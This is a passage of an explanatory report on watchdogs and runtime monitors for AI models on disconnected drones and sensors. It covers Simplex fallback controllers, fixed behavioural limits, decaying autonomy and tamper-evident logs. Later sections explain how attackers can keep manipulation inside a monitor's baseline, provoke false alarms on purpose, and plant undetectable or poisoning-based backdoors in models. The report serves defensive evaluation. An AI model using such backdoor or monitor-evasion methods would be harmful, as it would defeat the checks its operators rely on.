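- Switch to a fallback mode. The drone might follow a fixed route home, or rely on radar instead of the camera.
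- Stop. The device shuts down the affected function, or ends the mission.

A reload can restore a whole virtual machine, not only the model. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a hypervisor that can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore it from a trusted backup. They did not test this feature.

A fallback should work differently from the model it replaces. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) recommend switching to a smaller local model when a device loses its connection to a large cloud model. Both work at Google Cloud, which sells both kinds of model. Switching to a smaller model makes sense when the connection is lost, but a painted pattern that fools one model may also fool a smaller one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicates can share design faults, which are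 common in learned components, and favours using different algorithms or sensors.

Stopping the device is not always safe. *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (2018) considers responding to a detected attack with a safe mode that disables everything the controller can disable. This may or may not keep the system out of a dangerous state. A drone that switches off its motors will fall, although a ground sensor can safely go silent.

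Campbell assigns a fixed response to each of his four watchdogs:

| Watchdog | What it detects | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Unusual patterns of action | Reduce autonomy |
| Integrity | Signs of tampering with the model | Enter safe mode |
| Input | Adversarial or anomalous inputs | Reject the input and send an alert |
| Output | Unreasonable decisions | Flag for review and reduce confidence |

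Two of these responses rely partly on people. Without a link, an alert or a flag is only a log entry, so the drone also needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. The integrity response may also be too severe, because one flipped bit would end autonomous operation when a reload might fix it. In Campbell's safe mode, the system waits for manual control or physical recovery, but a jammed drone cannot do that in mid-air. Its operators need to define a safe mode it can carry out alone, such as landing at a chosen site.

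### The Simplex architecture

Campbell bases his watchdog on Simplex, which engineers originally developed to test new controllers on safety-critical machinery. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network.
- A simpler safe controller whose behaviour engineers have verified.
- A monitor that decides which controller is in charge.

The safe controller does not have to do the job as well as the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

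The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Engineers therefore estimate the region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller will bring the machine back to normal. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pole balanced upright on a rotating arm. Their monitor trusts the neural network while:

xᵀPx < 1

The list x contains the angles and speeds of the pole and arm, and P is a table of weights that engineers calculate beforehand. The result works as an instability index. It accounts for combinations of angle and speed, so a pole that leans left and is still falling left can score higher than one that leans equally far but is swinging back.

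The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when the index drops below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. The index grows with the square of the deviations, so 0.1 is roughly a third of the way from balance to the boundary.

In the experiment, a network with 769 weights and biases balanced the pole, with a new command every 4 milliseconds. After a strong push, the network drove the pole towards instability. The safe controller took over, steadied the pole and returned control to the network. Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds, but the round trip to the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, which left almost no spare time before the next command.

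A bad command can carry a machine across the region's boundary before the next check, so the monitor should check where the machine is about to be. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never arose in their tests. The step mattered a great deal for a wheeled robot.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) required a delivery robot to stay within one metre of its path. The robot chose a new command every 0.05 seconds. In 4,000 idealised simulations with reversed steering, looking one command ahead was enough to keep it within the limit. The table totals their results for the physical robot on circular tracks, where they injected faults into a conventional controller.

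| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Times the robot broke the limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The simulation's equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors. A watchdog that passes every simulated test can therefore still switch too late on a real machine. All three failures at 0.5 seconds happened when the robot had two safe controllers available. In the idealised simulations, the second controller let the main controller operate further from the path, but on the real robot it also added a way to fail.

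Jäger and colleagues then tested a neural network that had learned to steer from recordings of a human driver. The monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an outdoor track, the safe controllers intervened three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot strayed by no more than 0.41 metres. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attribute to discontinuities there. In the earlier tests, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, on an Intel processor far more powerful than a microcontroller.

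This is good evidence that Simplex can contain a neural network's steering errors, but weaker evidence that it can contain attacks, because nobody attacked the network in those three runs.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. They added a way to return control and to retrain the network that caused the switch. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so a neural network can serve as the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding.

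For a drone that classifies vehicles, Simplex solves only part of the problem. Its guarantee covers physical states such as position and speed, but not labels, which have no region of attraction. The drone could fly perfectly while reporting every armoured vehicle as a bus. In Campbell's design, the watchdog lowers the drone's autonomy when it detects an anomaly or a broken limit. The design borrows the switch from Simplex, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies because a mismatch with a baseline does not show whether the machine can still recover.

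### Limits that need no anomaly detection

A behavioural envelope is a set of fixed limits on what the system may do, whatever the model outputs. Nesti and colleagues used one on a rover with a lidar. As obstacles came closer, the safe side of the computer capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1 metre per second, then stopped it. The main computer could not change these limits, and they did not depend on the camera.

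To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the neural network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more than usual, but the speed caps slowed it near the walls and it completed the 20-metre course without an emergency stop. The researchers concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack, but the test does show that limits can contain a bad output that no monitor has identified as an attack. A cardboard box landing in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A human operator then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could resume. A disconnected device would need another rule for resuming.

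*A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) simulates an attack in which the attacker also silences the alarm. The attack begins at step 95, and the anomaly detector detects it at step 96, but the attacker suppresses the warning. At step 104, a separate check finds that the next step might break a safety limit, and the emergency controller takes over in time.

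Campbell proposes six kinds of limit:

- Actions: for example, the drone may classify vehicles but not attack them.
- Rate: at most three targeting recommendations an hour.
- Confidence: at least 95% for a classification.
- Consequences: estimated collateral damage below a set threshold.
- Place: only inside the area of operations.
- Time: only during the mission.

A separate component checks every action, blocks violations and alerts the watchdog. He estimates 1 to 5 milliseconds per check, depending on the processor.

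Some of these limits are more independent of the model than others. A manipulated model can report 99% confidence in a wrong label, so the confidence limit is weak protection. The place limit depends on a position that a false satellite signal could shift. The rate limit is much more robust because it allows at most 18 recommendations in a six-hour flight, whatever the model outputs, although all 18 could be wrong. Meyer and Larmanjat acknowledge that such controls reduce the impact of a harmful action but do not necessarily make it less likely.

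The enforcing component can fail too. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes an aircraft test that layers run-time protection, an envelope monitor and a human safety pilot on top of a neural controller. If the run-time protection fails, it sends a fault signal and the pilot can take over, but an isolated drone has no pilot. For AI that controls equipment, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends simple physical safeguards that work without the AI, such as emergency stops and spring-return valves.

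### Autonomy levels and authority decay

Reducing autonomy needs a scale. Campbell uses six levels:

| Level | What the AI may do | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing, because a human controls everything | Emergency fallback |
| 1, assisted | Make recommendations | A human is present |
| 2, partial | Carry out pre-approved routines | Intermittent connection |
| 3, conditional | Act within the envelope | Main mode when disconnected |
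| 4, supervised | Use full authority under monitoring | High-trust situations |
| 5, full | Act without restriction | Never authorised |

For an isolated drone, Level 2 is the lowest useful setting. Levels 1 and 0 need a person, so dropping to either means landing or stopping.

Campbell's preprint is inconsistent about the upper limit on autonomy. It sets a cap of Level 3 under disconnected, intermittent or low-bandwidth conditions, but lists "Level 3–4" as the maximum for its drone swarm. The swarm connects only in brief bursts, so the cap for intermittent conditions applies, and operators who follow Campbell's design should treat Level 3 as the maximum.

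Authority decay reduces permissions even when no check has failed. By default, it works like this:

| Time without verification | What the device may still do |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything approved before the mission |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify and report, but not recommend attacks |
| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its status |
| Over 72 hours | Protect itself and run a beacon |

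The reasoning behind the schedule is that undetected problems become more likely as time passes. The schedule limits how long an attacker can exploit a compromised device, provided the device protects its clock. It gives no protection on the first day, when the device keeps all its permissions.

These defaults do not fit either of Campbell's scenarios. His ground sensor has a thirty-day mission and must still detect with more than 90% accuracy on day 30, but without verification it would lose every mission function after day three. His drones fly for 8 to 12 hours, so they would land before the first reduction.

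He does say operators can set the thresholds for each mission. For the drone, the first reduction might come after two hours. The ground sensor could keep sensing and reporting for all thirty days but lose any riskier permission much earlier. If the link allows, a brief successful verification each day would also let the sensor keep its full permissions. Longer thresholds give an attacker more time, but false reports from one sensor do limited harm if analysts compare them with other evidence before acting.

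*ARC* (2026), a proposed governance system for robots, ties permissions to conditions instead of a fixed schedule. If a robot no longer meets the conditions for a permission, the system suspends that permission and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level without waiting for a human decision. A drone could combine this rule with a fixed schedule, so that a watchdog alarm lowers its autonomy early and the schedule lowers it eventually even if no alarm is raised.

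### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker can exploit automatic responses by setting off the alarm on purpose. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) describes how this could work against drones. If a drone hovers whenever it loses its link, an enemy can jam the radio to hold it in place, then shoot it down or capture it. If a drone destroys itself when its sensors indicate capture, an enemy could trigger the self-destruction with false sensor data.

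A watchdog can also be triggered through the model's inputs, because any monitor sensitive enough to detect a painted pattern will react when somebody displays that pattern deliberately. Reducing false alarms would not solve this, since the pattern is really there and the alarm is correct. Authority decay has a similar weakness, because under the default schedule an enemy can disable a device by jamming it for three days.

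One reply is that losing a drone's labels may be better than acting on false ones. This is reasonable for a surveillance drone with other drones nearby, but much less convincing for a medical device or a vehicle in traffic, where stopping can also cause harm.

It is better to match the watchdog's response to how hard the alarm is to trigger. Anyone beside the road can put an odd pattern in front of the camera, so an alarm about unusual input should lead only to a mild, temporary response. Changing the model's hash requires access to the device, so a hash mismatch justifies a stronger response. The watchdog should erase keys only when there is evidence of physical tampering, preferably from two independent sensors.

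Temporary responses also make it harder for an attacker to exploit the watchdog by provoking alarms. An attacker needs only one pattern if a single strange frame makes the drone land, but needs twelve well-timed patterns an hour to keep it in a fallback that lasts five minutes. In fallback, the drone should still do useful work, such as tracking vehicles with radar, and should not hover in a predictable place.

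An attacker can still disrupt the drone's work by triggering repeated alarms. If the watchdog ignored every alarm after the tenth, it would miss a real attack, but it can instead stay in the fallback longer each time. Designers cannot remove this trade-off, but they can ensure that the alarms that are easiest to trigger cause the least disruption.

### Logs, review and a new baseline

Once the link returns, people need a reliable record of what happened. Campbell wants the device to log every decision, rule check, alert and override. It links the entries with hashes:

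h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i)

Each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who controls the logging software could recalculate the whole chain, so the watchdog should also authenticate it with a key that the main computer cannot read. A protected counter helps reveal entries missing from the end of the log.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that the records also include firmware and model hashes, attestation results and sensor health. It wants tamper-resistant logs of human interventions so that organisations can learn from near misses. The drone should also save some of the frames that raised alarms, because an analyst cannot tell snow from a painted pattern from scores alone.

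Slow links limit what the base can collect. Campbell estimates about 1.8 megabytes of runtime storage a day. If all of that were log data, sending a day's worth would take 25 minutes at 9.6 kilobits per second and nearly 17 days at ten bits per second. On the slowest links, the ground sensor can send only a short summary of its alarms, and somebody has to collect the rest of the log in person.

Campbell makes review mandatory on reconnection. In his description, the device uploads its logs before anyone verifies the model. Checking integrity first is safer, because it shows how far to trust the other data:

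1. The base sends a fresh challenge and checks the model, software and settings.
2. It collects the logs and checks that the chain continues from the last entry it already holds.
3. Analysts examine the alarms and saved frames, and withdraw any reports they no longer trust.
4. They repair or isolate a compromised device, and renew the permissions of a sound one.

The order matters most for the last step, renewing permissions, because renewing a compromised drone's permissions under the default schedule would give the attacker up to another 24 hours of full authority. If the link lasts only a few seconds, the base could complete the integrity check, renew only the less risky permissions, and leave the rest until analysts have read the logs.

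Feretzakis and Papaspyridis expect governance to depend more on the integrity of local records and on human oversight as links disappear. Renewing the baseline depends on both. Campbell never lets a disconnected device change its own policy, and it should not change its own baseline either. If analysts conclude that snow caused the January alarms, they can use the saved frames to build a winter baseline, then test and sign it like the first one. Frames from a drone that failed its hash check should stay out of the new baseline, because an attacker may have influenced which ones it saved.

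## Manipulation that stays within the baseline

Manipulation can escape a watchdog if it changes nothing the watchdog measures, or shifts those measurements only within their normal variation. This can happen even when analysts have reviewed the baseline carefully, operators have chosen the thresholds well, and nobody has tampered with the watchdog.

### The most that any test can detect

Let P be the distribution of the watchdog's observations in normal operation and Q their distribution under manipulation. An observation could be a confidence score, an activation distance or a whole frame. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event A:

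TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

An alarm is one such event. Its probability is the false alarm rate α under P and the detection rate under Q, so:

detection rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

This limit applies to every test that uses these observations, even one with unlimited computing power. If manipulation doesn't affect the distribution of the observations, TV is zero and the watchdog flags manipulated flights no more often than normal ones.

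TV is awkward to calculate for a long series of observations. Statisticians often start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for telling Q from P. For n independent observations the divergences add up, and Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(nD/2)

With D = 0.00001 and 1,000 observations, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore detects this manipulation at most about 12% of the time.

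If a score follows a bell curve and manipulation shifts its average by δ standard deviations, the divergence D is δ²/2, so a divergence of 0.00001 corresponds to a shift of only about 0.0045 standard deviations. We can calculate the best test's detection rate exactly in this case, and it is 6.6%, barely more than the test's false alarm rate.

A shift of a given size becomes easier to detect as the watchdog collects more observations. At one observation a second, 1,000 observations take about 17 minutes. After 200,000, a little over two days, the limit on TV reaches 1 and no longer restricts how well a test can perform. By then, the best test would detect the same shift 64% of the time, and after thirty days it would almost never miss the shift. To stay equally well hidden, an attacker has to halve the shift whenever the number of observations quadruples.

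This result assumes that the operators know the normal average exactly, so it is less encouraging for a ground sensor on a long mission than it looks. An average taken from 1,000 baseline frames typically has an error of about 0.03 standard deviations, seven times the shift in the example. If cold weather moved the readings by a quarter of a standard deviation, that change would be over fifty times the attacker's. In practice, an attacker can usually hide far more within the tolerance that operators allow for harmless changes than within the statistical limit.

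Short manipulations are harder to detect because the watchdog cannot collect more data. Suppose an attacker needs the drone to mislabel 20 frames, and each manipulated frame shifts the score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The total divergence is 0.1, so even a test applied to exactly those 20 frames would have a detection rate at most 22 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

Reducing a frame to a confidence score can lower the total variation distance between normal and manipulated behaviour but never raise it, so a watchdog that keeps only the score may lose the evidence that would have exposed the attack. Adding a different kind of measurement, such as radar, can raise the limit on detection, but adjusting the threshold on the old score cannot.

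### Small changes and the harm they can do

One reply is that an attacker who must keep changes small can do only limited harm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues tested this idea on water treatment and electricity supply in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016).

Urbina and colleagues studied detectors that predict each sensor reading from a model of the physical process and compare the prediction with the actual reading. They assumed an attacker who controls a sensor or a piece of equipment such as a pump, knows the model, the test and the threshold, and adapts whenever the operators change the threshold. This attacker never sets off an alarm, so the detection rate is zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues therefore measured how far the attacker could push the process per unit of time, and compared this with the average time between false alarms.

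Most of the earlier detectors they surveyed judged each reading by itself, so every reading could be wrong by up to the threshold without raising an alarm. A CUSUM, the running sum described earlier, is much stricter because once the sum has reached its limit, each further reading can differ from the prediction only by the small allowance that the rule subtracts.

In a room-sized water treatment plant, one tank overflowed if the reported level was 0.3 metres below the real one. Checking each reading on its own prevented this only when the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The CUSUM could prevent a spill with about 170 minutes between false alarms. That interval is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, enough time for about three false alarms.

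The pH was harder to protect. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes, and none of the models could prevent an undetected attacker from eventually reaching that level. With the best model, the attacker would have needed more than five minutes, compared with less than three with a simpler linear model. The extra time is useful only if something else stops the attack before the pH falls below 5.

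The machine's ordinary controller can also limit the harm. Urbina and colleagues simulated a power grid in which an attacker falsified control commands. A controller that reacted only to the current error left the frequency permanently wrong. One that also reacted to the accumulated error brought it back to 60 hertz, although the temporary deviation could still be large. This correction did not help against false sensor readings. An attacker who controls every sensor and every piece of equipment can make the readings match the predictions exactly while steering the process however they choose.

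In the drone's case, the argument is more convincing for position than for labels. A navigation error that has to stay small each second takes time to carry the drone far off course, and an independent position check may catch it first. A label can't be slightly wrong in this way. The drone either labels the lorry as a bus or it doesn't, and an attacker may need only 20 wrong frames. For labels, the behavioural envelope is what limits the harm.

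Even where harm does grow in proportion to the change, the smallest changes are not always the least harmful, because they last longer before an alarm. Take a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, a limit of 5 and one reading a minute. Suppose that harm is the size of the shift multiplied by the minutes until the alarm. Bourazas's approximation, used earlier for run lengths, gives these averages:

| Shift in standard deviations | Average time to alarm | Harm before alarm |
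|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| 0.5 | 38 minutes | 19 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 hours | 35 |
| 0.15 | 4.7 hours | 43 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 hours | 31 |

The shift of 0.15 does about four times as much harm as the shift of 1, so a tester who tried only large shifts would badly underestimate the harm this watchdog lets through. The attacker in this table only adds a bias to noisy readings, unlike the attacker in the water plant. An attacker who could set each reading exactly might avoid the alarm altogether.

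### Backdoors older than the baseline

A supplier or an insider may plant a backdoor before the operators record the baseline. Every part of it, from the hash to the expected answers, then describes the backdoored model, so later checks all pass.

More thorough testing before the operators approve a model will not always find such a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in some settings, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. They consider a customer who pays a dishonest provider to train a classifier. The provider keeps a secret key, and anyone who holds it can change the classifier's answer by altering an input very slightly.

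#### What the 2022 proofs cover

One proof shows that a provider can hide a backdoor in any model if the customer can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The backdoor uses digital signatures, and without the key it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Adding reference inputs therefore doesn't help operators detect the backdoor, however cleverly they choose them. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs cannot make a new one without the key. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of computer security already relies on.

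This proof does not cover a customer who reads the weights. The added mechanism is part of the model, so an expert who examined the network might notice it. But operators cannot count on a little extra training to remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive such training.

A separate proof covers customers who have all the weights and the training data. In this case, the provider follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. This result is much stronger, but it applies to a much narrower set of models, namely those trained with a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. These problems involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for the Fourier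 method and a pattern hidden in random data for the single-hidden-layer networks.

A drone's image classifier has many layers, so the 2022 proof for readable weights does not apply to it. The theorems in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* rule out any general guarantee that inspecting a finished model will reveal whether its trainer was honest. They do not prove that nobody can ever find a backdoor in a neural network, though the paper is sometimes read that way.

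#### Extensions to deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the restriction to one layer matters. The 2022 proof starts from weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a clear standard for a clean model. A network with many trained layers has no such standard, and each layer changes the signal passed to the next.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random calculation that compresses the input. The remaining layers must neither greatly magnify small differences nor erase large ones. Inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as ordinary image pixels are.

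Within this class, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small, and it shrinks as the first layer compresses more strongly. The same kind of distance limits the watchdog's tests, but there it is measured on live observations instead of the model's weights. The small distance between models limits what an inspector can detect from the weights, however much computing power the inspector has, whereas the 2022 proofs assume that this power is limited.

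The backdoor also differs in letting its holder change an input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, so a network might treat an altered scene as the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can produce such pairs of inputs efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise one of the 2022 constructions because people without the key could produce stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor's owner. Their demonstration used small pictures of clothing, and many practical classifiers do not have a frozen random first layer.

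*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the 2022 method to modern image classifiers. It reports that accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 91% in one test and hardly changed in another.

#### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Results from October 2026 are better news for defenders. An attacker who cannot edit the model may still be able to add mislabelled examples to its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor cannot stay hidden in the cryptographic sense if its trigger rule enters only through these false labels.

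To install the backdoor, the attacker has to train the model on labelled examples until it learns the trigger rule well enough to recognise new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that has learned the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender's model to learn this way, the attacker's training fails too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker poisoned the training data with 10,000 trigger examples. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

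The proof depends on the defender having representative examples of triggers. An isolated drone has none, and full access to the weights does not provide them. In another experiment, the defender used a search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them according to how the model behaved. This worked about as well as having true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two text strings. It needed more examples as the number of strings increased, and at ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

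So the result is more useful at the base, after an incident has produced some triggers, than on the drone. It also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as in the attack on phone apps described at the beginning. Kaneko studied how to reconstruct the trigger rule, so whether operators can detect that a backdoor exists remains an open question.

#### Reducing the risk without finding the backdoor

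Operators who cannot reliably find a backdoor can try to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the provider prove that it carried out the training correctly. The customer could supply the random numbers, which would block the attack that tampers only with those. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach suits a provider that only rents out computers, and is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the provider to design the training.

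Adding random noise to each input before the model classifies it can disrupt a carefully placed trigger, and a drone could do this without a communications link. The defence requires a known limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise can also prepare a trigger that withstands it. Enough noise to stop a strong trigger might make the model useless on ordinary frames.

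*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor, or provably weaken it, without detecting it. The methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. They draw on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets the value at one input be worked out from the values at other, randomly chosen inputs. Whether such a method works depends on the structure of the correct labels. It is hard to see what structure of that kind the labels for photographs of lorries would have, so for now the methods are promising in theory but not ready to install on a drone.

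### Testing against an attacker who knows the watchdog

Urbina and colleagues first tested simple attacks in their water treatment experiments, and a CUSUM detector with a linear model caught all of them. They then showed that an attacker who knew the detector could drive the acidity past the danger level without raising an alarm, even when the detector used a more detailed linear model. The initial 100% detection rate therefore depended on which attacks they had tested.

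The usual way to compare detectors has the same weakness. Researchers collect a set of attacks, vary the threshold, and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The attacks stay the same at every threshold, whereas a real attacker who learned that the operators had lowered the threshold would choose a quieter attack.

Re-evaluations in 2017 and 2020 found that many published machine-learning defences failed against attacks designed to get around them. The closest recent parallel for a watchdog is the 2026 comparison by Hoque and colleagues, in which sensitive test inputs lost their advantage once the attacker knew how the tester had chosen them.

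A watchdog's thresholds may stay secret only until an enemy captures a drone. It is safer to follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows everything about the design except the secret keys. The random choice of reference inputs for the next check can also stay secret, as long as it really is unpredictable.

Testing against an all-knowing attacker can make a watchdog look worse than it is. In the power grid simulation, the attacker knew in advance how much electricity customers would use, which even the grid's own controller did not. Urbina and colleagues chose this as a worst case, and expect real attackers who tamper with equipment to be more cautious. A watchdog is therefore worth testing against an outsider with no information, an attacker who knows the method, and one who has examined a captured device. A watchdog that stops only the outsider may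 still be worth having, provided its operators know that it won't stop the others.

### Designing a fair test

No single setting suits the whole evaluation. Urbina and colleagues found data from working facilities best for measuring false alarms, but nobody can safely attack a working water system. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are less realistic. A physical test site falls between the two. For the drone, this suggests using ordinary flights to measure false alarms, staging attacks over a test range, and simulating anything likely to cause a crash.

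The operators should record the baseline and fix every threshold before collecting the test data. During the ordinary flights, the watchdog can run in shadow mode, logging the response it would have made without acting. These flights should cover software updates, dirty lenses, heavy processor loads and changes of season, because a deployed watchdog will encounter these conditions most often.

Measuring a watchdog's false alarm rate takes months. Suppose the operators want no more than one false alarm every 30 days on average. If false alarms occur independently, 90 days without any would give 95% confidence that the watchdog meets this target. A single false alarm during the test would raise the requirement to about 142 days. Ten sensors can together collect 90 days of data in nine days, but data from nine days in July would not show how often false alarms occur in January.

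A separate team should carry out the attacks, with access to the design, the thresholds and a practice device, but not the keys. It should try to cause as much harm as possible without triggering an alarm. Counting detected attacks is less informative, because an attacker does not choose attacks at random. Detecting 29 out of 29 attacks would support a claim of at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same collection.

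The test should include changes of many sizes, since the most harmful one may be of intermediate size. It should also include a model that already had a backdoor, unknown to the operators, when they recorded the baseline. The watchdog will probably miss this backdoor, so the test should measure how much harm the drone does before its fixed limits or expiring permissions stop it.

The table lists what the evaluators should report.

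| Quantity | How to measure it | A misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Average time between them, by season and type of device | A percentage per frame |
| Detection delay | Time from the first manipulated input to the alarm, including the slowest cases and the misses | The average over detected attacks only |
| Response time | Time from the alarm until the device is in a safe state | The time needed to calculate the alarm |
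| Harm before response | Wrong reports sent, metres off course or litres spilled | The size of the change in the model's score |
| Harm from false alarms | Missed work and any danger that the fallback mode causes | Assuming that a false alarm costs nothing |

The last row is easy to overlook. Some of the same researchers had earlier designed a control system that switches from sensor readings to predictions when it detects an attack. They checked that switching because of a false alarm would never make the process unsafe. A watchdog that can land a drone or close a valve should be checked in the same way.

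Finally, the evaluators should repeat the attacks on a simpler device that has only a hash check at loading and a behavioural envelope. If the full watchdog does not reduce harm much more than these two defences do, its extra cost and false alarms are hard to justify.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published field test of pre-positioned baselines combined with a local watchdog. Campbell has not tested the combination. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran experiments on a real offline device, and knew of no earlier study that combined a scale of connectivity with measurements of trust mechanisms on edge hardware. However, the mechanisms they tested did not include a behavioural baseline with a separate watchdog.

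A related proposal is at an even earlier stage. In the personal blog post *Multi-Layer Telemetry Correlation(MLC)*, Singh suggests detecting compromised edge devices from changes in how the whole machine behaves. Singh leaves tests on a Jetson and a Raspberry Pi, and tests against an attacker who disguises those changes, for future work.
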